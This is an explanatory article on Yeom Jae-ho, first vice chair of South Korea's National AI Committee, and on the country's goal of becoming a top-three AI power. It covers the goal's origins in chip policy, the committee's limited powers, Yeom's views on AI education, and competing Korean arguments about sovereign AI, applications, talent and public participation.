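# Yeom Jae-ho on South Korea's goal of becoming a top-three AI power

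## Who Yeom Jae-ho is and where the top-three goal came from

Yeom Jae-ho (염재호) is a South Korean political scientist and university president. In September 2024 he became the first vice chair of the National AI Committee, a new body under the president whose declared purpose was to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. That goal, known in Korea as "AI G3", is a few months older than the committee and has outlasted both the committee and the government that created it.

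### Career

According to *Jaeho Yeom*, a speaker's biography from the Taejae AI Forum, Yeom studied public administration at Korea University in Seoul and took a doctorate in political science at Stanford. Yeom taught public administration at Korea University from 1990 and became its 19th president. Yeom also chaired a policy advisory committee at the foreign ministry and sat on a presidential committee on science and technology policy. The biography describes a scholar of how governments organise themselves and lists no engineering training or work.

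Yeom has been the founding president of Taejae University in Seoul, which teaches all its courses online, since 2023. He told Financial News in *Beyond Using AI to Becoming 'AI Natives'... Start by Changing University Education* (2026) that the university records how long each student speaks in class and what they say, and uses AI to turn the record into individual feedback. He was still president in July 2026, when *염재호 태재대 총장 “학위 주는 대학원 아닌, AI로 미래설계하는 인재양성”* (윤, 2026), an interview in a Korean technology daily, described Taejae's plans for a graduate school of AI and future strategy.

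Yeom chaired the board of SK Corporation, part of the same group as SK hynix, one of the leading makers of the memory used alongside AI chips. The forum biography lists the SK and committee posts as current, so he held both at once if the biography was up to date. By March 2026, Financial News was describing the SK post as a former one.

### From sixth place to third

Yeom's formal role in AI policy began on 4 April 2024, when the science ministry launched an AI strategy council co-chaired by Yeom and Lee Jong-ho, then the science minister. The members included the heads of Naver, Kakao, KT, SK Telecom and Samsung's chip division. Asia Business Daily reported that Lee told them the aim was to become the "undisputed global G3 in the AI field". In the newspaper's English version, Yeom stated a higher goal, becoming "the world's best AI powerhouse".

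The council's job was to advise. Alongside it, the government committed 710.2 billion won (about $526 million) to 69 AI projects for that year. An accompanying forecast by the ministry and the consulting firm Bain & Company said successful AI adoption could be worth 310 trillion won a year to the economy as of 2026.

*Korea launches AI Strategy High-Level Consultative Council*, a report on the same meeting in the Korean business daily 매일경제, explains "G3" most clearly: Korea hoped to climb from sixth in the world to third, after the United States and China. The sixth place came from a 2023 ranking by the British company Tortoise Media. Korea was therefore treating the first two places as settled. Because the goal is a rank, Korea could improve a great deal and still miss it if other countries improved faster.

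Five days later, on 9 April, President Yoon Suk-yeol backed the goal at a meeting on the chip industry, promising that Korea would become one of the G3 in AI technology. Asia Business Daily's *'Semiconductor Issue Review Meeting' Hosted* lists 9.4 trillion won (about $6.9 billion) for AI and AI chips by 2027, a separate fund of 1.4 trillion won for AI chip companies, and a promise to raise the new strategy council to a National AI Committee that Yoon would oversee personally.

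### The chip plan behind the slogan

The full plan followed on 25 April 2024. 관계부처 합동's *AI-반도체 이니셔티브(안)* (2024), the joint paper in which the ministries concerned set out the AI-semiconductor initiative, proposed to reach the top three in AI by first taking first place in something narrower, low-power AI chips. Its argument needs a few terms, which also recur in the later debate:

- A graphics processing unit (GPU) is the type of chip, mostly made by the American company Nvidia, on which developers train and run large AI models.
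- Compute is the processing capacity available for training and running those models.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast stacked memory that sits beside AI chips, a field in which SK hynix and Samsung are leading makers.
- A neural processing unit (NPU) is a chip designed only for AI work, which Korean firms such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI make as an alternative to GPUs.
- A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which developers build many applications; HyperCLOVA X, from the internet company Naver, is a Korean example.

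Data centers worldwide used 460 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, and the ministries cited an International Energy Agency forecast of up to 1,050 by 2026, roughly what Japan uses. AI models were growing more than tenfold a year, while general-purpose GPUs improved slowly and memory lagged behind even the GPUs. The ministries concluded that pairing GPUs with memory would reach a limit, and that the next advance would come from low-power chips and from AI that runs on a device such as a phone or a car, without a data center.

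That would suit Korea, which by the ministries' count ranked first in memory for AI and second in contract chip manufacturing. The country already exported the phones, cars and appliances that would carry such chips. The ministries proposed to put processing functions into the memory itself, scale up Korean NPUs, and build data centers around Korean chips. These centers would run a model on a tenth of the energy used by the best GPU-based centers. The ministries also wanted to shrink large models to a tenth of their size and halve their power use while keeping 98% of their performance.

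The paper's second claim, which has more to do with the number three, was that only the United States, China and Korea have every layer of "sovereign AI", meaning AI models and infrastructure that a country develops and controls itself. The layers are a country's own cloud services, AI chips and models, and the public and private customers to use them. This is the government's own assessment, and it doesn't show that Korea ranks third, because a country can have all the layers and still rank well below third in most of them. The same paper reported that Korea's AI technology rose from 87.4% of the American level in 2019 to 89.1% in 2021, then slipped to 88.9% in 2022, and that the gap was widening again after the arrival of generative AI.

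The timetable was awkward too, because the ministries called the next three years the "golden time" that would decide the contest, but several of the projects meant to win it run much longer. The program for data centers with Korean chips, worth 940.5 billion won, runs from 2025 to 2031, and the main research program on human-level AI runs from 2026 to 2030. Most of the work toward first place in low-power chips, which was meant to help South Korea reach third place in AI, would therefore come after 2027.

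President Yoon still chose 2027, promising at the committee's launch on 26 September 2024 that Korea would become "one of the top three AI powers by 2027", as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Yoon "Leap to Top 3 AI Powers by 2027"*. He said that experts recognised six AI powers (the United States, China, Singapore, France, the United Kingdom and South Korea) and that, with more effort, third place was "not impossible". To come third behind the United States and China, Korea had to beat Singapore, France and the United Kingdom, none of which had a chip industry like its own. Neither the newspaper's report nor the official statement on the launch names a ranking that would show, at the end of 2027, whether Korea had succeeded.

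### How the committee worked

The cabinet approved the plan for the committee on 30 July 2024 (MLex, *South Korea finalizes plan to set up high-level AI committee*, 2024). A day later, *University president named as deputy head of South Korea AI committee* (Yoo, 2024) reported Yeom's nomination as the committee's only deputy head. Yeom thus moved from co-chair of a ministerial-level council to vice chair of its presidential-level successor. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had led AI projects at Google and Baidu, agreed to join the committee's global advisory group.

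The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024) describes the membership. The president took the chair. Thirty members came from the private sector and ten were ministers, and the president's senior secretary for science and technology and a deputy director of the National Security Office also had seats. Five subcommittees divided the work:

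| Subcommittee | Head |
|---|---|
| Technology and innovation | Cho Sung-bae, Yonsei University |
| Industry and public sector | Go Jin, former chair of the presidential committee on digital government |
| Talent and infrastructure | Kim Sun, Seoul National University |
| Law and regulation | Kang Min-goo, head of the law firm Doul |
| Safety and trust | Oh Hye-yeon, KAIST, the science and technology university |

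Safety had its own subcommittee, and the April plan had already listed AI safety among its nine research projects, but the agenda of the first meeting focused more on strategy and investment. Yeom presented the committee's "Vision and Mission". Yoo Sang-im, by then the science minister, outlined the national AI strategy, Kwak Noh-jung of SK hynix presented the private sector's investment plans, and a vice minister spoke on bringing AI into industry. Yoon also announced a National AI Computing Center, a large data center to be built with public and private money.

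### What a vice chair could decide

As vice chair, Yeom could decide very little alone. The clearest evidence is 국가인공지능위원회's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), the agenda paper on compute for the committee's third meeting, on 20 February 2025. It set out a plan covering compute, the development of Korean models, the recruitment of top researchers and lead projects for spreading AI through the economy. The science minister submitted the plan for adoption as attached, and the committee approved it. Members may well have shaped the text beforehand, and a vice chair probably had more chances to do so than most, but the paper gives the vice chair no separate role in the decision.

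The Korean law firm Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025) compares the committee with its successor and also concludes that the old one concentrated on giving advice. Its formal remit was wide, covering major AI policies, strategy for research and investment, data centers and regulatory reform. But it lacked the power to coordinate the ministries' policies and projects and to check whether they had carried them out. The government added both powers only when it replaced the committee. It also made the private-sector vice chair a full-time post then, whereas Yeom had done the job while running a university.

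On this evidence, Yeom could present the committee's vision, argue for it in public and try to win over the president and the ministers, but could not instruct a ministry or commit a budget. The compute program's record is therefore much more a test of the policy Yeom argued for than of Yeom's decisions.

The committee's legal backing was also weak. The AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed on 26 December 2024, gave it a statutory basis, with the president as chair and a majority of private members, as Shin & Kim noted in a summary of the law. But the act did not take effect until 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, and by then the committee no longer existed.

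### The change of government and the end of Yeom's term

Yoon lost office in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung, from the rival Democratic Party, won the presidential election in June. Lee's government replaced the committee with a larger National AI Strategy Committee, which opened on 8 September 2025 with three vice chairs instead of one. Lim Moon-young became the full-time vice chair but left in May 2026 to run for the National Assembly. Digital Today reported that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, filled in. Ha Jung-woo, formerly Lee's chief secretary for AI, took over on 31 August.

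The top-three goal survived all this. Asia Business Daily's *Presidential National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee Launched* called it a key pledge of Lee's administration, and 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the new committee's action plan, names becoming a top-three AI power as the official vision. The plan runs from 2026 to 2028, a year past Yoon's target date. It is also broader than the 2024 chip plan, covering twelve fields that include defense, culture and the spread of AI's benefits through society. Ha restated the goal in September 2026, in Financial News' *AI policy shifts from strategy to execution* (2026), and tied it to Korea's influence in the global AI supply chain.

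Exactly when Yeom stepped down is less clear, but it was no later than 4 September 2025, after a little under a year as vice chair. The decree that replaced the National Artificial Intelligence Committee took effect that day, as MLex's *South Korea enacts regulation on reorganized national AI strategy committee* (2025) reported, and the post disappeared with the committee. The profile at the foot of the March 2026 Financial News interview is therefore wrong to say that Yeom "is vice chair" of the committee. The interview itself correctly refers to Yeom's experience as its "inaugural vice chair".

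## Yeom's case for a top-three Korea

Yeom made his case in interviews, a speech and a newspaper column between March 2023 and November 2026. Most are about education, and one is about chips. None gives his whole argument for AI G3, and some steps are missing from all of them.

### A change of civilization, and rules for it

Yeom starts by comparing digital technology with the mass production of the 20th century, which made people prosperous but left behind pollution that nobody had planned for (*Creating a Digital Rights Charter, an Expression of Korea's Confidence*, an interview in Asia Business Daily, March 2023). *University president proposes strategies to thrive in AI-driven era* (Choi, 2024) reports that he told a business forum in Seoul on 8 May 2024 that most people's thinking was still stuck in that century. He also predicted that 85% of the jobs of 2030 would be ones that did not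 exist in the 20th century. Choi gives no source for the number, which is hard to believe because most of today's nurses, drivers, cooks and farmers would have to change occupation within six years.

A month later, in June 2024, Yeom applied the idea to countries in *Why politicians cannot match corporate leaders*, a column for the Korea JoongAng Daily. He discussed the arrival of AI alongside the collapse of the liberal world order and wrote that every country was now desperate to protect its own industry. He warned Korea with a story from the 1590s. King Seonjo had sent two envoys to Japan, and one came back certain that an invasion was coming. The other, his deputy, privately agreed but told the court otherwise because he feared the effect at home. Japan invaded in 1592. This story is the closest Yeom comes to explaining why AI decides a nation's standing, and it would apply to any large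 shock from abroad.

As far as is known, Yeom has not explained why third place is within reach, and he gave no reasons for his higher aim of April 2024 either. The nearest thing to an explanation is in the 2023 interview, where he said that success in television drama and music had given Korea confidence and asked why it could not lead in digital matters too.

He was talking there about writing rules. The science ministry had just made him chair of a Digital New Order Council, a group of about 20 experts who were to draft a digital bill of rights. The harms Yeom listed were false information and plagiarism (GPT-4 was then new), phone scams, hacking and pornography. He wanted standards in place before the harm was done. His model was the US Food and Drug Administration. Anyone can develop a drug, but it needs the agency's approval before others will recognise it. Yeom hoped Korea would lead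 in working out the digital equivalent.

That is the fullest statement on regulation he is known to have made. He hardly discusses the subject in later interviews, and no comment from him on the AI Basic Act or the safety of advanced models has surfaced, although his committee had a subcommittee for each. When Financial News asked him in March 2026 whether AI would weaken students' memory and critical thinking, he replied that he once knew about 100 phone numbers by heart and now could not recall two, and that human abilities were simply changing. He did not address critical thinking, which is one of the skills his own university promises to teach. He was just as relaxed about jobs, saying that living on a company salary is only about a century old and that a universal basic income might free people from it.

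### Chips and the state

In the 2024 column, Yeom presented semiconductors mainly as a source of income for Korea. He wrote that chips were the country's largest export and that Samsung and SK hynix met about 20% of world demand. Of the 34 trillion won in corporate tax that 1,975 listed companies paid in 2021, Samsung paid 7.7 trillion and SK 3.6 trillion, together a third. When the chip market slumped in 2023 and neither company could pay corporate tax, the public finances suffered badly. The government had argued in its chip plan two months before the column that strength in memory would help Korea build better AI, but Yeom did not make that argument.

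His comparison with other countries is a list of what they were spending on chips:

| Country | Public money for chips, as Yeom gave it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 73 trillion won ($53 billion) | Make at least 20% of the world's chips at home |
| China | More than 65 trillion won | Third national chip fund |
| Japan | More than 35 trillion won | The Rapidus consortium, TSMC's factory in Kumamoto and other programs |

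He complained that the Korean government offered only financing and tax breaks, because it feared public hostility to the chaebol, the family-controlled conglomerates. Samsung planned to invest 300 trillion won and SK 122 trillion won in factories at Yongin, south of Seoul, but local opposition was delaying construction. A bill to strengthen the power grid for chipmaking and another to extend chipmakers' tax benefits had failed in the previous National Assembly because the main parties were fighting each other.

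So Yeom expected companies to pay for the factories while the state supplied power, land and laws. Whether he also wanted subsidies on the American scale is unclear, since he named no sum. His own figures suggest that money was the smaller problem. The two companies' plans for Yongin came to 422 trillion won, more than twice the three foreign programs put together, and it was neighbors and legislators who stood in the way. (The comparison is rough, because the foreign subsidies were meant to draw in private money as well.)

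Yeom was also asking for more state help for a group he had helped to govern. He had chaired the board of SK since 2019, and the column closes with a question from Chey Tae-won, the group's chairman, about whether the country would be fine if left unattended. The author's note mentions only Yeom's university posts. The facts about Yongin may still be right.

By March 2026, Yeom expected less of the state. He told Financial News that governments might come to play only minimal roles while companies did far more to set society's agenda. That was a forecast, and he may not welcome it, but it is in tension with a national plan that depends on public money.

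Yeom has made no known statement on the National AI Computing Center or on buying GPUs. Asia Business Daily's *Choi Acting President*, a report on the meeting of 20 February 2025 that approved the compute plan, lists him as present but quotes only Choi Sang-mok, then acting president. In these sources, Yeom compares Korea with the United States, China and Japan, but not with Singapore, France or the United Kingdom, the countries that matter most for third place.

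### The "AI native"

Yeom has much more to say about people. His central idea is the "AI native", a term he credits to Stanford for someone who uses AI as fluently as a native speaker uses a language. He expects AI to become part of how people think, the same way typing did. People who drafted by hand and then typed up the result used to insist that they could not think any other way, he said, but now everyone thinks while typing. He said science and engineering students at Seoul's top universities already ask AI about experiments before they ask a professor.

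For the national part of his argument, Yeom compares the present with the 19th century. Japan founded universities and began modern education with the Meiji Restoration of 1868, while Koreans kept attending village Confucian schools and taking civil service exams until late in the century. Yeom said that debating whether universities should adopt AI is like debating back then whether to adopt modern education. He did not mention that Japan annexed Korea in 1910, but nearly all Korean readers would know this.

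He drew a second lesson from the same period, about what counts as learning. Korea University began in 1905 as a vocational school with two departments, law and economics, which people then regarded as practical skills. Both are now among the country's most prestigious subjects. Yeom expects the ranking of subjects to change just as much again, with imagination and the ability to solve complex problems becoming more valued and memorised knowledge less so.

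In his account, the universities are badly placed for this. For 20 or 30 years evaluators have judged professors and universities almost entirely on research, so professors write papers with their graduate students, teach undergraduates from textbooks and test them on what they have memorised. He does not think American universities have solved the problem either, and compared the elite ones to aircraft carriers, too large to turn easily.

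His remedy is for each university to change only 10% of what it does, for instance by giving a tenth of its undergraduates personalised instruction with AI support, online courses or study abroad. He said that changing even 5% would give a university a large competitive advantage, whereas trying to change everything at once would almost certainly fail. He admitted that the experiment would need significant investment but gave no figure.

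This is sensible advice from a scholar of organisations, though Korean universities are no longer hesitating as much as the 19th-century comparison implies. Times Higher Education's *South Korea's universities can't drive its AI transition without better policy* describes an AI curriculum across all of Korea University, announced in 2026, and a program at Chonnam National University that has given all staff and students free access to eight generative AI tools since December 2025. Both reach far more than a tenth of the students, but Yeom is asking universities to change how classes work, which is harder.

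### Taejae as the working model

Yeom has tried this at Taejae. In 2023 he described to Asia Business Daily a university with fewer than 20 students in every class and 12 weeks of training for professors before they start. Students learn three personal skills (self-directed learning, critical thinking and creativity) and three social ones (communication, empathy and sustainability). They leave deep specialisation until graduate school. At the time, the plan was for students to spend four semesters in Japan, the United States, China and Russia, studying how those countries became powers.

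The latest account is from 18 November 2026, when Yeom spoke at a conference at Korea University. Jhoo (2026), in *University leaders call for practical AI training, commercialization*, reported that he tells professors, "Don't teach anything at all," and has them lead discussions. Classes are in English. AI tracks how long professors and students speak and how students show skills such as critical thinking. Students spend semesters in cities such as Tokyo and New York and return to Korea in their fourth year for a final project.

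Taejae is hard to judge as a model for the country because it is new and well funded for its size. It opened in 2023 and its first entrants have only just reached their fourth year, so nobody can yet say how its graduates fare. Jo Chang-geol, founder of the furniture company Hanssem, was putting in 300 billion won, which Yeom expected to last about ten years. With the planned intake of 200 students a year, that comes to about 37 million won per student per year, not counting fees. A large university could copy the discussion classes, but it would probably need new money to offer them to even a tenth of its students.

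The new graduate school applies the idea to working life. In July 2026 Yeom told 윤 that robots would take over production and AI would take over the office work that had developed to manage it. He said people should therefore start from deep knowledge of their own field and ask how AI could change it. The school has two majors. AI convergence strategy begins with tracks in finance and in culture and content, and aims to train strategists who can plan an organisation's move to AI, rather than AI engineers. Future governance strategy deals with problems such as population decline and geopolitical conflict. Yeom expected the school to open in September 2026, and in October the same newspaper reported that Taejae was recruiting master's students to start in March 2027.

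### Whom Korea is short of

Korea's shortage of AI specialists is well documented. Asia Business Daily's *"Even Those Are Secondhand" Only 2 Units at Korea's Top KAIST*, from February 2025, cites an OECD index showing that Korea had a net outflow of 0.3 AI specialists per 10,000 people in 2023, the fifth-worst result among 36 countries. The index is based on LinkedIn profiles, so it misses anyone who does not use the site. Israel is strong in AI but did worse than Korea, so an outflow does not rule out a high rank. The *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index 2025*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, put Korea's AI talent gap at 7,841 in 2022.

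Companies agree that AI talent is scarce. In a 2023 survey by the Software Policy Research Institute, which Asia Business Daily also cites, 81.9% of respondents reported a shortage, and AI companies lacked 14.3% of the staff they needed. The gaps were especially wide for people who run and manage AI systems (22.9%) and for AI consultants (22.1%). The shortage of consultants helps Yeom's case, because a consultant who understands finance and can plan a bank's use of AI is very close to what Taejae's graduate school wants to produce. On a panel with Yeom in November 2026, Yap Peng Tan of VinUniversity in Hanoi said the real shortage was of people who combine knowledge of a field with practical AI skills, Jhoo reported.

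Better undergraduate teaching, however, would do little to give Korea more top researchers, because the country already trains researchers and then loses many of them. Kim Doo-hyun of Konkuk University, who sat on the committee's talent subcommittee, told Asia Business Daily that ten AI graduate schools had produced a considerable number of people but that many left because foreign companies paid more. Those who stayed lacked equipment. KAIST had about 40 GPU servers for national projects, and only two contained the H100, then the standard Nvidia chip for advanced work. Researchers at Korea University joined a waiting list for such chips. The head of the company Maum AI said that good researchers came once it had spent a year's revenue on 100 H100s. A more inspiring first degree would not raise researchers' pay or give them more chips, and it might even add to the number who leave.

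The state has bought many more GPUs since then, but according to a Digital Today commentary by Hyun-chul Kim, head of the Korea Artificial Intelligence Association, academics receive virtual slices of three companies' data centers, for at most 12 months per project. Asia Business Daily's *Building Infrastructure Comes First for Becoming a Top 3 AI Power* reported in July 2025 that universities also lacked the servers, rooms and professors to meet soaring demand for computing courses. Yeom's program needs some compute, but he has not discussed the subject.

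Yeom also blames universities for rewarding research above teaching, and he is probably right about undergraduate education. But a country that wants third place in AI needs research of the highest quality, and professors who spend more time leading discussions will have less time for research. Yeom told Financial News that the "top 1%" might create the systems that support everyone else, but he did not explain how Korea would train or keep such people.

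While Yeom was its vice chair, the committee announced measures in February 2025 that included research money to attract leading people from abroad, intensive support for new AI researchers in Korea, and graduate schools run with industry, according to Venture Square's *National Artificial Intelligence Commission, 3rd National Artificial Intelligence Commission held*. In June 2025 KAIST and three other science institutes, working with the science ministry, launched InnoCORE, a research group meant to stop the brain drain and bring in foreign talent, according to the American Ceramic Society Bulletin's *AI with national nuances*. These measures can affect where a researcher works next year, but a student who enters a reformed university in March 2027 will finish a first degree in 2031 and a doctorate some years later, after the current action plan ends in 2028. There will also be fewer such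 students, because Korea is aging at one of the fastest rates in the world. Chang (2025), in *Korea's AI ambitions meet demographic reality*, wants the government to build this limit into its AI strategy.

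## Other Korean views of how to compete

Yeom has said little about how Korea should divide its effort between building AI and using it. Other Koreans have argued about this since he was vice chair. One of the fullest exchanges was a round table on how to reach the top three, which the Korean Academy of Science and Technology held on 29 April 2025. Cho Sung-bae, head of the technology subcommittee of Yeom's committee, chaired it, and the head of the committee's support office spoke first.

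### Use before building

Kim Jin-hyung, the second speaker, ran an AI laboratory at KAIST from 1985 to 2014. His talk is listed in the proceedings, 한국과학기술한림원's *AI 3대 강국을 향한 우리의 전략* (2025), as "The country that uses AI well is the true AI power," with a subtitle describing a policy strategy centered on use. By contrast, the plan that 국가인공지능위원회 had approved two months earlier put compute first and the spread of AI through the economy last.

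Kim explains his reasoning more clearly in *AGI시대의 도래, 대학교육의 역할을 다시 묻는다* (김, 2026), his slides for a March 2026 lecture on universities. He compares AI to electricity. Open-source models and cloud services have made AI easier to start using, and once someone has paid for the training and the servers, he writes, handling more work costs nothing extra. What matters then is the ability to plan something valuable with it. One example he gives is JPMorgan's contract-reading software, which replaced 360,000 hours of expert work.

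The claim about costs is too strong. Every answer from a model takes chips and electricity, so a country that uses AI heavily also needs a lot of compute. Kim also supports his opponents' case when he states on another slide that a foundation model's abilities strongly affect whatever people build on it, and that such models gain considerable influence over their users.

Joo Young-seop of Seoul National University, a former head of the government's small-business agency, proposed a compromise at the round table. Korea would follow the United States and China in core technology, aiming for third, but try to be first in applying AI to industries where it is already strong, such as chips, cars, batteries and robots. He argued that third place alone means nothing in digital markets, because the top two take everything. Like Yeom, he took his example from the Japanese invasions of the 1590s, but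 he chose a victory, in which Admiral Yi Sun-sin drew a much larger fleet into a narrow strait. Joo thought a company's data and know-how matter more in industrial software than the underlying technology. In robots and other machines that move, low power consumption is decisive, and Nvidia's GPUs are weak there.

Lee Je-hyun of the Korea Institute of Energy Research, who sat on the committee's industry subcommittee, was less sure that using AI can come first. He said that Google's AI Co-Scientist had matched ten years of human research in two days, but only because it ran on a strong model, Gemini 2.0. He argued that a weaker model would be little help with work as hard as forming hypotheses.

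Lee also had an unusual explanation for the talent shortage. He said many companies and public bodies already have people who could introduce AI, but they keep quiet because they have seen colleagues who showed such skills get more work and little reward. Training more people would not change that. He compared the problem to Korea's reforestation in the 1960s, which he said succeeded because the money went into coal mines before saplings, so that people no longer had to cut trees for fuel.

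This is awkward for Yeom, whose remedy is mostly education. Yeom agrees with Kim, however, about nearly everything concerning universities. Kim also thinks that memorised knowledge is losing value and that professors should design questions instead of explaining answers. Yeom's "AI native" is in effect someone who uses AI well. In May 2025 he chaired the keynote and panel discussion at a forum on AI in industry, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Manufacturing AI Will Drive Korea's Growth*. The two differ more over how far to trust AI. Kim devotes many slides to the false answers that models generate, which he thinks can never fall to zero, and he leaves the checking and the final decision to people. Yeom has been much more relaxed about what people might lose by relying on AI.

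### Applications before sovereign models

Ahn Cheol-soo is a software entrepreneur turned politician in the People Power Party, which governed under Yoon. He sponsored one of the bills that became the AI Basic Act. In an interview with The Asia Business Daily (2026), held on 28 July and published in August, he said Korea is too far behind the United States and China in talent and capital to compete with them in general-purpose models. He said Korea should keep the core technology and knowledge, but "simply fixating on competing to develop our own models isn't the answer".

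Ahn cites the personal computer as a precedent. Korea never made its own DOS or Windows, yet Koreans used these systems to create the Hangul word processor, the V3 antivirus program (which Ahn himself created) and the internet companies Naver and Daum. He wants Korea to build on open-source and foreign AI models in the same way, in manufacturing, healthcare and robotics, where it has an advantage. He also wants to digitise the country's historical records and train AI on them. He pointed out that the translation of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty led to the film *The King and the Clown* and the television drama *Dae Jang Geum*.

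Ahn also thinks the government focuses too much on AI. He expects quantum computing and small nuclear reactors to matter as much over the next five to ten years, and data centers need the reactors' electricity anyway. So he would put AI under a presidential chief for all of science and technology.

Ahn and Yeom are both frustrated with the National Assembly, where party disputes have held up technology bills, and both see Korean culture as an asset. They disagree on regulation. Yeom wanted standards in place before any harm was done. Ahn accepts rules against fundamental risks but says South Korea, as a latecomer, should lean toward promoting industry and revise the AI Basic Act at least once a year. Yeom leaves open how to keep the best researchers, while Ahn would let professors work as company executives or start businesses while keeping their university posts.

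President Lee had already answered this kind of argument in June 2025. According to Financial News' *Is it like saying we shouldn't farm because Vietnam has rice?* (2025), he compared opponents of sovereign AI to people who would give up farming in Korea because rice is cheap in Vietnam. The comparison is a little unfair to Ahn, who would keep the core capability, but it does point to the weakness in his Windows precedent. Windows kept running on Korean computers whatever Washington decided, but a supplier can withdraw a model that runs in an American data center.

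On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds, according to *'AI 주권'시대...K-AI 생태계 구축 전략 시급* (이, 2026). The newspaper column *AI 주권, 흩어진 GPU로는 지킬 수 없다* (김, 2026) reported that Korea's internet security agency and several chip and telecom companies lost access to the models overnight. The order lasted 18 days.

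Ahn gave his interview four weeks after the order ended and did not mention it. Part of his plan would still work under another such order, because nobody can switch off an open-source model that a Korean company has already downloaded. The order is a bigger problem for the "AI umbrella" that Seo Yong-seok of KAIST had proposed in *The Wave of AI Innovation* in February 2025. Seo wanted Korea to rely on the American AI ecosystem much as it relies on the American nuclear umbrella.

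### Korean models and a place in the supply chain

Both men who have held the full-time vice chair's post since Yeom's committee closed want Korea to build, but they describe success differently. Lim Moon-young, the first, measured it by the growth of companies. "Growing an industry ultimately means growing companies," he said in Financial News' *The key task for becoming a Top 3 in Artificial Intelligence* in March 2026. In his view, the concrete result of the top-three goal would be Korean counterparts to OpenAI and Anthropic that are larger than the country's flagship exporters of chips, ships, steel and cars.

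Lim has given the clearest picture of AI G3 of any official, and it is very demanding. Lim valued OpenAI at $840 billion and Anthropic at $380 billion, and named three Korean unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) as evidence of potential. A company worth $2 billion would have to grow 190-fold to reach Anthropic's valuation. Two of the three, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, make NPUs, so only Upstage resembles the companies Lim wants Korea to match.

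Ha Jung-woo, the current vice chair, cares more about what other countries would lose without Korea. He came to government from Naver, where he headed an AI research center. In December 2025, while still at the presidential office, he said in The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Aims for Standalone Global No. 3* that it was no longer possible to rank countries by their best chatbots. He thought better measures would be how much AI adds to GDP and how widely other countries use Korean AI.

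Ha did not expect Korean AI to beat China's. He gave the example of a Chinese system that scores 100 points and costs 100 won, and a Korean one that scores 90 and costs 110 to 120. The Korean system costs 22 to 33% more per point, but Ha believed that many middle powers would still choose it because they fear depending on China and do not want to commit fully to the United States. Korea can offer them memory chips, NPUs, data centers, language models and industrial robots together, and he told The Asia Business Daily that no other country has this combination. He called buying GPUs the ticket to take part.

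If Korea cannot take third place alone, Ha proposes a "Top Three Alliance" of middle powers as a fallback. This might be good policy, but it changes the goal, since Korea would share third place instead of holding it alone. The strongest candidates for the alliance, including the United Kingdom, France and Canada, are also Korea's rivals for third place.

The American order gave Ha a more urgent argument for Korea to keep the ability to make the best AI models itself. The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* reported that on his first day as vice chair, he warned that export controls on these models could return at any time and that unequal access could open gaps between nations. Yet he would not promise to continue the government's foundation model project in its present form, and said the committee should review whether it was still viable. His newest definition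 of the top three, influence through the supply chain, also involves other countries. He told Financial News that Korea could be an equal partner for developing countries that want sovereign AI.

The government wants Korean models to reach at least 95% of the performance of the latest global ones. An analyst at SPRi, the software policy institute that Kim Jin-hyung once headed, noted in 2025 that this target rises every time someone releases a better model. The analyst also thought that building every layer at home was neither cost-effective nor necessary. Hyun-chul Kim of the Korea Artificial Intelligence Association warned in Digital Today in May 2026 that sovereign AI might amount to no more than Nvidia chips on Korean soil. Ha accepts some of these objections, and wants more suppliers and more Korean NPUs. But until those NPUs can replace GPUs, Korean developers would still need American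 permission to get their next generation of chips, though not to keep using the chips already installed.

Lim and Ha share Yeom's belief that national standing is at stake, and Ha's idea of teaching AI to experts in cars and shipbuilding is close to the plan for Taejae's graduate school. But Yeom wrote about chips as a source of income for Korea, while Ha sees them as a reason for other countries to need Korea. Yeom also suspects that governments may come to play a minimal role, whereas Ha wants his committee's assessments to count in every ministry's performance review and budget.

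### Who gets a say

Chang Yeo-kyung, executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, objects to how all these plans are made. In *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1. Who Does Technology Control?)* (2026), an interview for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German foundation close to the Greens, she said that "AI policy should be treated as social policy, not just industrial policy". She says that the science ministry in practice runs the National AI Strategy Committee, that about 80% of the committee's members are men, and that very few represent citizens or workers.

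Chang's best example is care for the elderly. The action plan proposes to put care robots in homes, which would help the robot industry and delay the move to nursing facilities, which cost the state more. Chang says there was hardly any discussion of whether old people would get better care, because the welfare ministry had little influence. She also says that a bill to speed up data centers went through only the National Assembly's science committee, although data centers affect the environment and the people living nearby. Her coalition of civic groups heard of the bill after the committee stage, and the full Assembly passed it within days.

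Chang wants people to participate rather than reject AI. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 3. The Dilemma of Civil Society)* (2026), she explained that she sees both forcing a technology on people and demanding that they refuse it as a kind of determinism. Participation by civic groups helped secure a right to an explanation in the AI Basic Act for people affected by AI decisions, although the procedure for using it remains unclear.

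She describes a more telling failure in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*. The justice ministry planned to have AI track the faces and movements of airport passengers, but dropped the project after protests. By then, contractors had trained their systems on about 170 million immigration records. The people who sued could not prove that their own data were among them because the state would not say whether they were. In 2026 the Constitutional Court dismissed the case because the project had ended.

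One of the three policy aims that 국가인공지능전략위원회 set out in the action plan is an "AI basic society", in which, Ha explained, everyone would have the benefits of AI as a basic right. Lim described welfare payments that people would receive without applying. The state would have to gather citizens' personal data to make these payments, and Lim expected people to be able to opt out, after a public consensus. The airport case suggests that an opt-out does little to protect people who cannot find out how the state uses their data.

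Chang is less convincing when she rejects the assumption that consultation slows industry down, because she gives no evidence against it. According to APC, an international network of digital rights groups, companies fear missing a "golden opportunity" to develop AI, while civic groups fear missing one to set up its governance.

Yeom's views were closer to Chang's in 2023, when he was working on the digital bill of rights, than in his later column on chips. He treated the local opposition at Yongin as a cause of delay, whereas Chang would want those neighbors consulted.

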